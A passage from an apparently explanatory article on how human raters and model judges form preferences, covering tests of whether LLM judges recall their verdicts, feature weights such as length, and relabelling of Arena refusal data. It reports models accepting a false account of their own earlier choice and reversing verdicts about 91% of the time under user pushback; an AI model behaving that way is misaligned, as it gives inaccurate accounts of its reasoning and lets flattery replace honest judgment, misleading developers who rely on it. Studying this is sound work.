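The models could still see their earlier replies, so they may have noticed the error just by rereading them. When Wu let the models state only a choice, without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false account. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six other models almost never accepted the false account either way.

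Open disagreement had a much greater effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, said the other answer was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This is a good reason not to let users or developers argue with a model judge. The problem is smaller in routine labelling, where the model judges each pair once and nobody replies.

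Neither test reveals which cues led to the original choice. A model could correctly recall every verdict and still have based most of them on response length. The models tested are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Anyone using a model judge today would need to repeat the tests, preferably with edited pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

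### Is self-insight still necessary?

Developers mostly don't need raters to understand their own judgments in order to find the cues that drive them. They can measure how much jargon matters from 2,500 labels and a set of edited answers, without asking raters about it. Raters' comments can still suggest cues that the analyst hadn't thought to measure, but so can the automatic methods.

A developer can't tell from the weights which cues ought to count. For questions with a known answer, the developer can check whether confident or detailed answers are more often correct, without consulting raters. Tone, layout and many questions of value have no comparable test, so somebody has to decide which cues should count.

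*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that Arena's voters strongly disliked refusals, even of harmful requests, while the raters of HH-RLHF preferred an assistant that avoided unethical requests. Relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data improved the resulting model's score on a safety test by 37%, with no loss of general performance. The researchers had found the voters' preference statistically and didn't need their explanations to correct for it. They overruled the preference because they thought it was wrong. Many people would agree, though a voter who thinks that assistants refuse too much might object.

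The same work proposes adapting models to individual users on selected features only, so that someone could get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting answers that suit their politics. Here too, a person chooses which of the statistically estimated weights to use.

If raters' own wishes should decide which cues count, a developer can show raters their fitted weights and ask whether they approve. This demands less of raters than self-insight does, because they only have to say whether they want a cue to influence them, not work out whether it did. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes up the closely related idea of putting what a preference model has inferred into plain language and editing it in that form.

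Their answers could be unreliable too, since few people would admit to liking padding. So the developer could also show them pairs of answers that differ only in padding, and tell them that this is the only difference. Raters who still choose the longer version probably do like it. If most of them switch to the shorter one, the developer has good reason to remove the weight on length, even though that weight accurately described their earlier choices.
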